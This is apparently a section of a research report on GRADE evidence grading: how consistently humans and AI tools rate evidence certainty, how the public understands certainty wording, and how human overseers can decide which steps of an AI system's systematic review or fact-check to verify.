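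Cochrane's editors and one of the authors, Hemilä, argued about the evidence on the length of a cold in Livingstone, Lasserson and Hemilä (2017), *Cochrane Central Editorial Unit Pre-Publication Screening Report*. The editors objected that the authors had rated trials at low risk of bias merely because the reports called them "randomised" or "double-blind". They said stricter ratings would lower the grade for every outcome. Hemilä replied that researchers often run trials better than they describe them. He added that a double-blind trial must have hidden the treatment assignments from the start, because people who already knew the assignments could not become unaware of them.

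Hemilä's argument holds only if the label "double-blind" is accurate. In his own reply, he mentions a trial in which the placebo was lactose, which tastes sweet, unlike vitamin C. People who guess that they are taking the vitamin may report shorter colds, and an effect of 8% is small enough for this to matter. Leaving out trials that weren't randomised and double-blind changed none of the authors' conclusions. Under the Core GRADE rules, similar results count against lowering the grade, but this comparison relied on the same labels that the editors distrusted. Hemilä's case is much stronger for the first question in the table, because poor blinding would tend to make vitamin C look better and so can't easily explain a finding of no effect.

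The editors also objected that the authors had counted colds instead of people. Two colds in one person aren't fully independent, so counting them separately can make the interval too narrow. Hemilä answered that in one trial, the length of people's first two colds explained only 5% of the variation in the length of their third. The editors also wanted the grade lowered for indirectness, apparently because many of the trials were old. As Hemilä said, GRADE's definition of indirectness doesn't include age, though a trial's age could matter if diets have changed since.

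Even raters who agree about all of this can end up grading nearly opposite statements. For an adult whose cold would otherwise last five days, daily vitamin C shortens it by about 0.4 days, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. One rater grades the statement that vitamin C shortens colds. The whole range is above zero, so this rater lowers the grade only for risk of bias and reaches moderate. Another rater thinks anything under half a day is unimportant, and grades the statement that vitamin C makes little or no difference. This rater lowers the grade once for imprecision, because the range extends past half a day, but not for risk of bias, because the likely bias exaggerates the benefit. The result is also moderate. An overseer who sees only "moderate certainty" next to "vitamin C and the length of colds" can't tell which statement was graded.

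Later work could change which difference counts as important. *Market analysis of vitamin C-containing dietary supplements in Germany and the USA* describes a newer meta-analysis by Hemilä and Chalker, in which regular vitamin C shortened severe symptoms but not mild ones. Someone might take a daily tablet to spend less time in bed, even if they wouldn't take one to end a runny nose ten hours sooner.

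For treatment from the first symptoms, the rejected update pooled 12 studies of ordinary doses and found colds 2.4% shorter, with an interval from 7.1% shorter to 2.3% longer. In a single trial of 8 grams on the first day, colds were 19% shorter. The update graded both results high, which it defines as meaning that further research is very unlikely to change our confidence in the estimate. Yet its conclusions describe the 8-gram result as important only "if the finding is repeated" and call for more trials. A single trial that needs repeating shouldn't have the top grade. The illustrative "moderate" in the table reflects the unexplained difference between that trial and the rest.

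Finnish editors who summarized the Cochrane review gave the whole review one letter grade, B, and lowered it for unexplained variability in the results. Nobody in these disputes seriously contested the main effect sizes. The raters disagreed about which flaws mattered, and the Finnish editors also combined four questions that have different answers.

### How often human raters agree

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) tested whether GRADE makes raters more consistent. Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group each rated the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then using GRADE. Reliability for two raters, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Pairs who discussed their grades and submitted a joint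 one were no more reliable.

These figures probably make individual raters look more consistent than they were. Mustafa and colleagues also report reliability for three and four raters. Their values match what a standard formula predicts if every figure describes the average of several people's grades. If so, agreement between two raters was only about 0.5 to 0.56 with GRADE, and below 0.2 without it. The improvement is still large. Some of it may be due to the order, since everyone had already thought about the evidence once before using GRADE, but that is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

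Agreement between reviewers varies in other studies. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had two experienced reviewers grade 29 comparisons from three systematic reviews, and their agreement ranged from poor to moderate. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a 2026 review, one reviewer's kappa with three colleagues was 0.5, 0.75 and 1.00. So when an AI system disagrees with one person's grade, a second person might have disagreed just as much.

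### One weak component

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a tool that grades evidence from randomised trials with an adapted version of GRADE. On 115 Cochrane reviews, its grades matched the human ones 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. That isn't far below the estimate for two individual people in the study by Mustafa and colleagues, although the two studies used different statistics and different evidence. The developers also measured four components separately:

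| Component | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imprecision, judged by the number of participants | 0.97 |
| Risk of bias | 0.73 |
| Inconsistency, judged by a statistic called I² | 0.90 |
| Quality of the review's methods | 0.98 |

If the errors were independent and any one of them made the final grade wrong, the tool would be right 0.97 × 0.73 × 0.90 × 0.98 of the time, or about 62%. The paper doesn't make this calculation, and the close match with 63.2% may be partly luck, since errors often occur together and some don't change the final grade. Perfecting only the risk of bias judgments would raise the product to 86%, while perfecting the other three components would raise it only to 73%, so an overseer with time to check one component should check risk of bias.

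That check would miss indirectness and publication bias, which none of the four components covers. The number of participants is also a crude measure of imprecision, because a large review can still have an interval that crosses the threshold. The developers conclude that full automation is not appropriate yet and that people should use the tool alongside their own judgement.

### Why a simpler tool scored almost 100%

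In *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) report a much better-looking result. They wrote rules for three GRADE domains and applied them to 374 comparisons between treatments. The rules' overall grade matched the reviewers' final grade for every comparison with only one study and for 96% of those with more.

It would be wrong to conclude that these rules are much better than URSE. The two tools did different jobs:

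- Two people had already judged how directly each study answered the question, and the rules also took each study's risk of bias as given. URSE's weakest component was risk of bias.
- The rules covered risk of bias, indirectness and inconsistency, but not imprecision or publication bias.
- The reviewers saw the suggested grade and then confirmed or changed it, so some of the agreement may be deference, as in the Google DeepMind experiment.
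- In 292 of the 374 comparisons, there was only one study, and a single study can't be inconsistent with itself. The 96% comes from the other 82, so the grades differed in about three cases.

The high agreement does show that reviewers who have judged the individual studies rarely object to a fixed rule for combining those judgements. This fits the RoB 2 results, where computing the ratings by rule generally brought models' ratings closer to those of experts. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* (Stewart, Higgins and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier tool that divided the work similarly. Reviewers answered checklist questions about the studies, and a statistical model turned their answers into probabilities for each domain.

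Kamso and colleagues could find out how much of the 96% agreement is deference by having some reviewers grade the same comparisons before seeing the suggestion. The test should focus on comparisons with several studies and on close calls, because a rule and a person will nearly always agree on the easy ones.

### The official tool and what it leaves to people

The GRADE Working Group is building its own tool, GRADErater. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled GRADE*, list seven principles for it:

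- compliance with current GRADE guidance
- transparency
- human oversight
- explicit decision rules
- ease of use
- understandability
- continuous improvement

The developers used official GRADE sources to write rules for every domain, had GRADE experts validate them, and built a first version of the tool. When the paper appeared, they were still evaluating that version's rules and screen design, and the Working Group had not yet formally approved it. The developers plan to add generative AI later and haven't yet published results on how closely the tool's grades match those of human raters.

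Guyatt's group is working on a separate AI tool for Core GRADE. In Guyatt (2026), *GRADE Meets AI*, he lists what a person still has to specify or check:

- the original PICO question
- the source for how common the outcome is without treatment
- whether to grade any effect or only an important one
- the minimal important difference for every outcome
- whether an estimate is so close to zero that the statement should become "little or no difference"
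- which statistical model to use for pooling the studies
- how much weight high-risk studies need before they dominate
- which subgroups to examine, and which one should show the larger effect

He adds that the list is incomplete, and that the AI should justify each key decision so that a person can check it.

Several of these choices decided the vitamin C grades above. Whether 20 or 50 fewer colds per 1,000 is worth a daily tablet depends on what people want, and no trial report contains the answer. A better model could suggest a sensible figure and show how a different one would change the grade, but somebody would still have to accept the figure. Guyatt's other reason for keeping people involved, that AI tools weren't trustworthy enough in January 2026, is more likely to become outdated.

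He also says that the person needs a deep understanding of GRADE. This is true of someone who has to set all the thresholds, but an overseer doesn't always have to set them. If a tool displays "we treated half a day as the smallest important difference", a patient with no training can say whether they agree, but most patients would have to leave the choice of a statistical model to an expert.

### Models that believe weak studies

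A system that skips these steps and reads the studies directly may overstate how certain the evidence is. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions based on the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews. Each model received the studies behind a conclusion and had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with a treatment, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there was too little data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60.4% of the time.

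The models did worse as the reviewers' certainty fell, and worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". They tended to choose a definite answer that looked plausible. The pattern remained when Polzak and colleagues told the models to summarise each study's design and population and to grade the evidence before answering. The researchers conclude that the models lacked scientific scepticism towards low-quality findings.

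That is probably right, but the benchmark exaggerates the problem in two ways. The models had only the abstract for 215 of the 329 articles, and an abstract often omits the flaws that made reviewers doubtful. The answer key also treats "no significant difference" as "no difference". Under GRADE these aren't the same, since a small trial can fail to find a significant difference even when the treatment works. "Uncertain" might have been a more careful answer to such a question than the one in the key.

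Another of the paper's results is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the reviewers' conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. But Polzak and colleagues counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 reached the reviewers' conclusion from that study alone. The questions on which all the studies agreed were therefore ones the model had already got right from each study separately.

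Current models are several generations newer, so the 62% is weak evidence of how they would score. The 2025 result is more useful as a warning about what to test. A good test would include many questions on which careful reviewers remained uncertain, and would count a confident answer to them as a serious error. Some researchers already use newer models for part of the work but do the grading themselves. For *Induction agents for emergency tracheal intubation in critically ill adults*, a 2026 review, Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the data and a language model drafted the risk-of-bias ratings, which people then checked. One researcher assessed the certainty of the evidence and another reviewed the result.

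### Claims outside medicine

GRADE's five reasons for doubt apply to many claims that have nothing to do with treatments. For the claim that fewer than 1,000 wild water buffalo remain, they might look like this:

| Reason | What would lower the grade |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The surveyors counted only where buffalo are easy to see |
| Inconsistency | Separate surveys gave very different totals |
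| Indirectness | The surveys are old, or included domestic buffalo |
| Imprecision | The plausible range runs from 600 to 3,000 |
| Publication bias | Park officials had a reason to hold back low counts |

The starting levels carry over less well. They are meant for questions about whether one thing causes another, and a count of buffalo needs no control group. GRADE already makes a similar exception within medicine. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues accept a database of 97,000 colonoscopies as high-certainty evidence of how often the procedure causes serious bleeding, because people who haven't had the procedure rarely bleed in this way. By the same reasoning, a good survey of buffalo could start at high. But a claim that a tax cut created jobs is about a cause, so a study without random assignment should start at low, as it would in medicine.

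*Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a review of AI-written clinic letters, started every outcome at low certainty, the usual level for studies that aren't randomised. This included readability, which was measured by formula. All five outcomes ended at very low. For readability, the starting level made no difference, because the reviewers found serious inconsistency, indirectness and imprecision, and three such reasons are enough to bring even high-certainty evidence down to very low.

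*Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* reviews evidence on using language models to test second-language learners. It replaces standard GRADE, which was a poor fit because it was developed mainly for research on interventions, with a custom scheme. The scheme grades evidence by how rigorous the methods were, whether the findings were consistent, whether the studies covered enough kinds of learner, and whether others could reproduce the work. These criteria suit the material better, but a "moderate" from a custom scheme doesn't necessarily mean the same as a "moderate" from GRADE, so an overseer needs to see the scheme as well as the grade.

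Many political claims have no body of studies to grade. The evidence for whether a politician bought shares on a certain day is a dated financial disclosure, and ten newspaper articles that repeat it don't make the claim more certain. An overseer checking such a claim needs to see the document itself and know whether it is genuine.

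## Telling non-experts how certain the answer is

A grade such as "moderate certainty" helps an overseer only if they understand it as the raters meant it. The best evidence on this comes from trials of health information, where professionals understood grades fairly well but members of the public often didn't. In one large pair of trials, most members of the public misjudged how sure they could be, even with the best wording.

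### The standard wordings

GRADE's standard sentences state the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence separately. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, give a template, shown here in part for a treatment that reduces something:

| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Results in a large reduction | Reduces slightly | Results in little to no difference |
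| Moderate | Probably results in a large reduction | Probably reduces slightly | Probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | May result in a large reduction | May reduce slightly | May result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

"Likely" can replace "probably", and "the evidence suggests" can replace "may". Santesso and colleagues give the example of a review of waiving fees for cataract surgery. About 1.9 times as many people had the operation when it was free, but the certainty was low, partly because the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.3. A reviewer should therefore write that waiving fees "may increase" surgery, not that it "increases" surgery, which would make readers think the matter was settled.

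To choose the wording, Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people. Most produced reviews or guidelines, and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. Some respondents complained that "may" could equally mean "may not". The plan had been to revise any wording that more than 40% rejected, but "suggests" stayed in the template even though more than half found it unacceptable for low certainty. The survey shows which wording experts were willing to use, so trials are needed to test what readers understand.

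### Professionals reading a table

In *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 1*, Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 290 clinicians, guideline developers and researchers to one of two summary-of-findings tables, which list a review's main results with a certainty grade for each. Both tables covered the same review of probiotics for children taking antibiotics. The new version put the reason for each grade beside it, showed the calculated difference that probiotics made, and added a "what happens" column with a standard GRADE sentence.

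| Question | Right with old table | Right with new table |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the grade for side effects low? | 82% | 89% |
| Which result for children under five is most certain? | 90% | 97% |
| How many fewer children under five get diarrhoea? | 35% | 98% |
| Which statement best represents the results on side effects? | 26% | 88% |

Most people could find and read the grade in either table, but few could combine the grade with the effect when using the old table. The new table combined them in the sentence "There may be little or no difference in adverse events", so some of the 62-point gain may come from recognising that sentence rather than understanding it. An overseer who finds the right sentence is still better off, but may not know how much doubt "may" expresses.

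*The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a review, found five other trials with professionals, and their results were mixed. In one, adding a summary table to a review raised the share of readers who could state the risk without treatment from 44% to 93%, but two of the five found no significant difference between formats. The fact that readers like a table is also poor evidence that they understand it. In user tests for *Facilitating evidence uptake*, public health decision-makers in German-speaking countries all liked the summary-of-findings table, but most had trouble understanding it.

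### What the public understands

Santesso, Rader and colleagues (2015), in *A summary to communicate evidence from systematic reviews to the public*, gave 143 members of the public in five countries either Cochrane's existing plain-language summary or one in a new format. Readers understood the new format better, whatever their level of education. Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, object that catchphrases in the new summary may have led readers to the right answers without improving their understanding.

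Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) tested GRADE's wording more directly in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*. They ran nearly identical trials in the United States and Norway, and analysed answers from 995 adults who didn't regularly wear glasses. Everyone read a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Each version of the summary described the certainty in GRADE's language or in plainer language such as "not very confident", or didn't state it explicitly. Half the versions also gave a margin of error.

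Participants then said how sure they were about the effect of glasses. The right answer, out of four, was "mixed but more unsure than sure". Adding up the counts from both countries gives these shares of right answers:

| How the summary described certainty | No margin of error | Margin of error shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not explicitly | 31% | 33% |
| In GRADE's language | 37% | 33% |
| In plain language | 44% | 32% |

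Holst and colleagues conclude that plain language helps and GRADE's language doesn't. The first claim is well supported when there is no margin of error, but the second is too strong because the seven-point gap between the two wordings could easily be due to chance. Even the summary without explicit language about certainty said that glasses "probably" don't cause important harms, so the trials mostly tested whether adding a statement about certainty to already hedged sentences helps.

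Neither wording helped once the summary included a margin of error. People who saw the margin alongside the plain language more often answered "very unsure", perhaps because they now had two reasons for doubt. But without the margin, only 2% of people understood that glasses might slightly reduce or slightly increase the risk, compared with about 27% of those who saw it.

A grade can also change what people would do without improving their understanding. In Norway, among people shown no margin of error, 42% answered correctly whether they saw GRADE's language or no explicit language about certainty. Yet GRADE's language cut the share who would probably wear or recommend glasses during a surge in cases from 23% to about 7%.

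### What "low" does to trust

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, showed Americans an infographic about eye protection and COVID-19. It gave the chance of infection or transmission as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. In the second of two experiments, 1,191 people saw these figures with the quality of the evidence labelled "high", labelled "low" or not labelled. They gave ratings from 1 to 7:

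| Label | Trust in the information | How effective eye protection seemed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| None | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Low | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that people who see no quality label respond as if the evidence were of high quality, though the unlabelled group's responses were only about two-thirds of the way from the "low" group's to the "high" group's. They acknowledge that people may instead assume middling quality when there is no label, and react more strongly to a low label than to a high one. Either way, a fact-check that leaves out a low grade will make its answer look better supported than it is.

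The first experiment, with 949 people, compared the terms "quality of evidence" and "certainty of evidence". People's trust and intentions were much the same with both terms, though they found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, ran three more experiments with 6,489 people in the United Kingdom, about the share of confirmed COVID-19 cases that ended in death. Calling the quality of the evidence "low" again lowered trust more than calling it "high" raised it. Saying that the quality "could be high or could be low" lowered trust about as much as saying it was low. If a system says "I couldn't grade this", readers may therefore take that as a bad grade.

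People ought to trust a poorly supported figure less, so a fall in trust isn't a fault in the label. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) rewrote persuasive messages to be more open about risks, benefits and uncertainty, and reached the conclusion in their title. None of these experiments can show whether trust fell by the right amount.

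Hedged verbs seem to convey uncertainty less effectively than labels. Büchter and colleagues randomly assigned 1,727 Germans to read one of eight descriptions of an invented tinnitus drug. Of those told that "studies show" it "can" help, 15% thought the benefit was proven, compared with 11% of those told that "studies indicate" it "may" help, a difference that chance could easily explain. Naming one source of doubt, such as unpublished studies, also made no clear difference to how effective the drug seemed.

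Büchter and colleagues conclude that even expressing a lot of uncertainty had little impact on readers, but their results are also compatible with a somewhat larger effect. Of those who read the unhedged version, 67% thought the drug was proven to help or might help, compared with 53% of those who read the hedged version with three reasons for doubt. However, the planned analysis didn't include a comparison of these two groups, and choosing the most extreme groups afterwards exaggerates differences. Readers in all the groups were about equally willing to take the drug.

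### Small, false or merely uncertain

Readers can mistake low certainty for a small effect. In the cataract review, free surgery may nearly double the number of operations, although the certainty is low. A small effect can also be backed by good evidence, as with the finding that daily vitamin C makes hardly any difference to whether most people catch a cold.

Büchter and colleagues think this confusion is the most likely reason their wordings had so little effect, but they didn't test it. The experiments on eye protection offer some support for this explanation, because the same figures looked less impressive beside the word "low". But that reaction can also be sensible, because someone who doubts a study that found a large benefit may expect the true benefit to be smaller.

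A reader may also take "low certainty" to mean that a claim is false. In *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats*, a participant warned that people misread "very low certainty" to mean that a treatment doesn't work. This mistake is especially easy to make in a fact-check, where readers expect a verdict and "very low" looks like a bad score for the claim. A short sentence could prevent it, such as "The treatment may work, but the studies are too weak to tell."

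### One finding, four ways

Suppose someone claims that probiotics prevent diarrhoea in young children taking antibiotics. The effect, grade and reason below come from Carrasco-Labra and colleagues' table, and the 95% figure is invented.

| Display | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | True. |
| Verdict with model confidence | True (95% confident). |
| Effect with grade | Probiotics probably reduce diarrhoea in children under five who are taking antibiotics. About 9 in 100 get it with probiotics and 22 in 100 without. Moderate certainty. |
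| Effect with grade and reason | The same text, followed by: "The certainty is moderate, not high, because the trials lost touch with many of the children." |

The trials support giving the effect with an explicit grade over giving the effect alone. They didn't compare either with a bare verdict or with model confidence, so the argument against those displays is based on the information they omit. "True" doesn't tell a parent how much probiotics help. It may also lead them to apply the answer to a nine-year-old, although for children over five the evidence is of low certainty and the plausible range includes a slight increase in diarrhoea. The model's 95% confidence doesn't help with this because it describes the system, not the probiotic trials.

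The evidence for adding the reason is weaker. In the last of the 2022 experiments, people trusted the figure about equally whether or not "low" came with an explanation. In Carrasco-Labra and colleagues' study, 86% of the professionals did prefer having the reasons in the table. But the new table changed several things at once, so its better results don't show what the reasons contributed. The best argument for including reasons is that an overseer can check them. An overseer who reads that "the trials lost touch with many of the children" can look up how many dropped out, which "moderate" alone wouldn't tell them to check.

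When the evidence is graded low, Büchter and colleagues suggest stating its quality first, because a warning may work better before the information than after it. They also suggest calling any result below moderate certainty "unclear". That would be simpler, but it would hide the difference between a treatment that may help a great deal and one that nobody has studied properly.

### Grades on AI fact-checks

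No experiment appears to have tested whether a GRADE-style rating helps people judge AI fact-checks. None of the fact-checking displays described earlier included one. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studies how warnings affect how much people who look for health information with language models trust AI, and how confident they feel about deciding when to use it. Neither outcome shows whether they judge a particular answer correctly.

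AI systems have begun to grade the evidence. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system for writing clinical guidelines in which two AI agents grade the evidence separately and an expert decides when they disagree. This safeguard won't catch a mistake that both agents make.

People will probably interpret "low", "may" and missing grades in a fact-check as they did in the health trials, whoever wrote the fact-check. It is harder to predict how much a grade will change their trust, because the 2022 experiments named no source for the information. People may react differently to "low" from an AI system than from a health authority.

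The trials provide much less evidence about whether readers can catch a wrong grade, since most of them measured only whether readers understood or trusted what they saw. The experiments on eye protection come closest to testing this. The original infographic, published by *The Lancet*, graded that evidence as low, so the people who saw "high" saw a wrong grade. They trusted the information more than the people who saw the right grade, but nothing on the screen could have shown them the mistake.

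A wrong grade can do more harm when readers understand grades better. Suppose a system overlooks the missing children in the probiotics trials and grades the certainty of the result as high. A reader who knows exactly what "high" means will be too sure of the result, while one who ignores grades won't be affected. If overseers follow every grade, their judgements of certainty will be only as good as the system's.

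Giving reasons only for lowered grades won't solve this, because a grade that is wrongly high will come with no reason to check. A screen for overseers should also give the facts behind a high grade, such as "the trials have results for 97% of the children", with a link to the count. An experiment could show people AI fact-checks with no grade, a grade alone, or a grade with these facts and their sources. Some of the grades would have to be too high and some too low, and the experiment would measure how often people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

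## Deciding which steps a person should check

Few overseers have time to check every step behind an AI system's answer. They also can't assume that their checks will improve the answer, because machines now do some steps better than trained people.

### Steps that machines do better

The clearest case is otto-SR, a system that Cao and colleagues (2025) built from language models to carry out systematic reviews. The latest version of their paper, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compares it with graduate-level researchers on two steps, screening and data extraction. Screening means deciding which of the articles found by a search are eligible, and data extraction means copying results and other details from the eligible ones into a table.

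| Task | otto-SR | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping eligible articles (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Rejecting ineligible articles (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The screening test used 32,357 records from five reviews, and the extraction test used 4,495 values from 495 studies. According to the otto-SR project page (2025), the system ran on GPT-4.1 and o3-mini-high. Both models are old by now, so a system running on current ones would probably do better.

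Judging by these figures, a person's time would probably be well spent checking the records the system keeps. Suppose a search returns 3,000 records, 30 of them eligible. A system with otto-SR's scores would keep 29 of the eligible records and about 62 ineligible ones. An overseer could remove the ineligible ones by reading those 91 records, but would have to read about 2,900 rejected records to find the one eligible study among them.

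The overseer should also be slow to overrule the system just because they disagree with it. Suppose a person who gets 79.7% of values right repeats the work of a system that gets 93.1% right, and their errors are independent. Only the system will be right on 18.9% of the values, and only the person on 5.5%. When exactly one of them is right, the system is the one that is right 77% of the time. Disagreements would still expose about 80% of the system's errors, so each one is a good reason to reopen the article.

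### Who decided what was correct

The screening test counted an article as eligible if the original reviewers had included it after reading the full text. If they had overlooked an eligible study, anyone who kept it was marked wrong, and a study that everybody overlooked had no effect on sensitivity. This probably doesn't explain the 15-point gap between otto-SR and the researchers, since both were scored against the same standard. A bigger worry is that the models' training data may have included the published reviews.

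For extraction, blinded adjudicators first checked the original reviews' data to determine the correct values. This is fairer to a system that correctly disagrees with a review. But if the adjudicators looked only at disputed values, any error that otto-SR shared with the original review would have counted as correct.

Cao and colleagues built the standard for risk of bias in the same way, from 345 studies. otto-SR's agreement with it was 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.95 for a tool for non-randomised studies and 0.74 for a tool for studies of diagnostic tests. These figures are far higher than the kappas for earlier models but aren't comparable with them, because they use Gwet's AC2, which stays high when nearly all ratings are the same. If two raters each call 95 of 100 trials low risk and agree on 94, kappa is 0.37 but the two-category version of Gwet's measure is 0.93. The researchers also didn't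 rate these studies for comparison, so the result doesn't show that otto-SR judges bias better than people do.

The last test was closest to real use. otto-SR reproduced and updated the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews and found 114 eligible studies, compared with the 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the reviews. Two people then reviewed every discrepancy, so the final results reflect their work as well as the system's. With the verified data, results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

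### People checking a machine's extraction

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested the more usual arrangement, in which a person checks what an AI has extracted. They used 9,341 data items from 63 studies in six ongoing systematic reviews. In one group, Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other, people did all the work.

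| | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, which matters more than the two-point difference in accuracy. But the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently and had to use their own judgement to classify errors. A preprint of the study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls the standard of comparison "enhanced human data extraction". If that standard started from the human-only group's data, it may have favoured that group.

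No group used Claude alone, so the study can't show how much the person's check added, but 9% of items were still wrong after a person had verified them. With error rates of 9% and 11%, both methods must have been right on at least 80% of items, yet their data matched on only 77.2%. Some of the mismatches were therefore between two acceptable answers, so an overseer who compares two extractions should expect some false alarms.

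Two smaller studies also support sharing the work between people and AI. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers got 85% of extraction tasks right with an AI system's answers and 80% without them. Having the answers also cut their time per task from 114 seconds to 83. They said the answers needed checking but helped them find the right part of the article. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two participants picked the ten articles most likely to be relevant from sets of 100. When an AI system had already ranked the articles, they found 71% more of the relevant ones in 44% less time. Each study had only two participants, so the results could depend heavily on who they were.

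### Errors that are easy to overlook

When models extract data, their most common error is often leaving a value out. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 extract data from 36 studies of sepsis treatment. Missing or incorrect values made up 91.4% of the errors, and the models rarely invented anything. For outcome data, such as the number of deaths in each group, between 73% and 93% of each model's errors were omissions.

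The models extracted 82% to 92% of the background items without error, but only 28% to 81% of the outcome items. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a background item counted as error-free if about 80% of the information was there, while an outcome had to have the right numbers. Still, a wrong number of deaths is more likely to change a review's result than a slightly incomplete description of the patients. Outcomes were also less stable, and each model gave consistent outcome data over three sessions only 45% to 66% of the time. Running an extraction twice is therefore an easy way to find values that need a check.

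*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a much larger test, with 51,352 data points from completed reviews. The data that the AI systems extracted were nearly always right, with a median accuracy of 100%, but the systems left out a median of 8% of the data. They omitted more when a study had many subgroups or when its findings weren't statistically significant. Omitting nonsignificant findings is worrying because it makes treatments look better than they are. Checking each number in the completed table won't reveal these omissions, so the overseer has to start from the article and look for data missing from the table.

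Accuracy also depends on the subject. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, mean extraction accuracy was 73%, and a quarter of the cost figures were wrong.

Any of these scores may be too high for another reason. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies that tested language models on 440 review tasks. In 99.8% of the tasks, the researchers didn't report fixing the test set before adjusting their instructions to the model. Someone who keeps rewording a prompt until the model does well on certain articles has partly fitted the prompt to those articles. Some researchers may have fixed the test set first without reporting it, but a reader can't tell which ones did. The studies also scored only 0.30 out of 1 for describing the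 model and 0.12 for information about a protocol. Cao, who led the work on otto-SR, is a coauthor of the paper.

If an overseer plans to leave a step unchecked because the system scored 98% on it in a published test, they should first try the system on a few dozen of their own examples.

### Four ways to choose

An overseer can check every step, a random sample, the steps where the system is least confident, or the steps that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. Suppose a fact-check has 20 steps, one is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. If the overseer checks the wrong step, they spot the error 90% of the time. If they check five steps at random, their chance of catching the error is 5/20 × 0.9, or 22.5%. To reach 80%, they would have to check 18 of the 20.

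Suppose that only five of the 20 steps could change the conclusion. The table is based on the assumptions that the five steps with the lowest confidence contain half of all errors, and that confidence is unrelated to a step's importance.

| What the overseer checks | Chance of catching any error | Chance of catching an error that changes the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 steps | 90% | 90% |
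| Five at random | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| The five least confident | 45% | 45% |
| The five that could change the conclusion | 22.5% | 90% |

The last method misses as many errors as random checking, but most of the errors it misses don't change the conclusion. It also works fairly well when the overseer misjudges which steps are important. An overseer who correctly identifies only three of the five important steps will still catch 54% of the errors that change the conclusion.

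Many errors are harmless. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, about seven in ten of the errors that remained after a person's check weren't major. In nine of the 12 Cochrane reviews that otto-SR updated, the new data didn't change statistical significance.

Checking every step is reasonable for a short fact-check, but the 90% figure probably won't hold for someone checking their two-hundredth step. Choosing steps by the model's confidence helps only if low confidence predicts errors. In the routing experiments described earlier, it predicted them well in one case and poorly in others.

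Random checks are much better for estimating a system's error rate than for catching errors in a particular answer. If an overseer checks 300 random steps from many fact-checks and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no errors are found, 3 divided by the number of steps checked gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. If the overseer spots only 90% of errors, the limit rises to 1.1%.

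### Finding the steps that matter

A step deserves a check if it is fairly likely to be wrong, if an error there would change the answer, and if the check is quick. The first section's rule can be adapted to a single step. Let *e* be the chance that the step is wrong, *q* the chance that correcting it would change the conclusion, *d* the chance that the overseer would spot the error, *L* the time lost by accepting a wrong conclusion and *c* the time that the check takes. The check is worthwhile when

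*e* × *q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here are some invented values for a claim about a treatment:

| Step | Chance it is wrong | Chance an error changes the answer | Product | Minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question has the right population and comparison | 5% | 80% | 4.0% | 2 |
| Missing data in the largest trial | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 5 |
| Number of events in the largest trial | 8% | 50% | 4.0% | 3 |
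| Number of events in the smallest trial | 8% | 2% | 0.2% | 3 |
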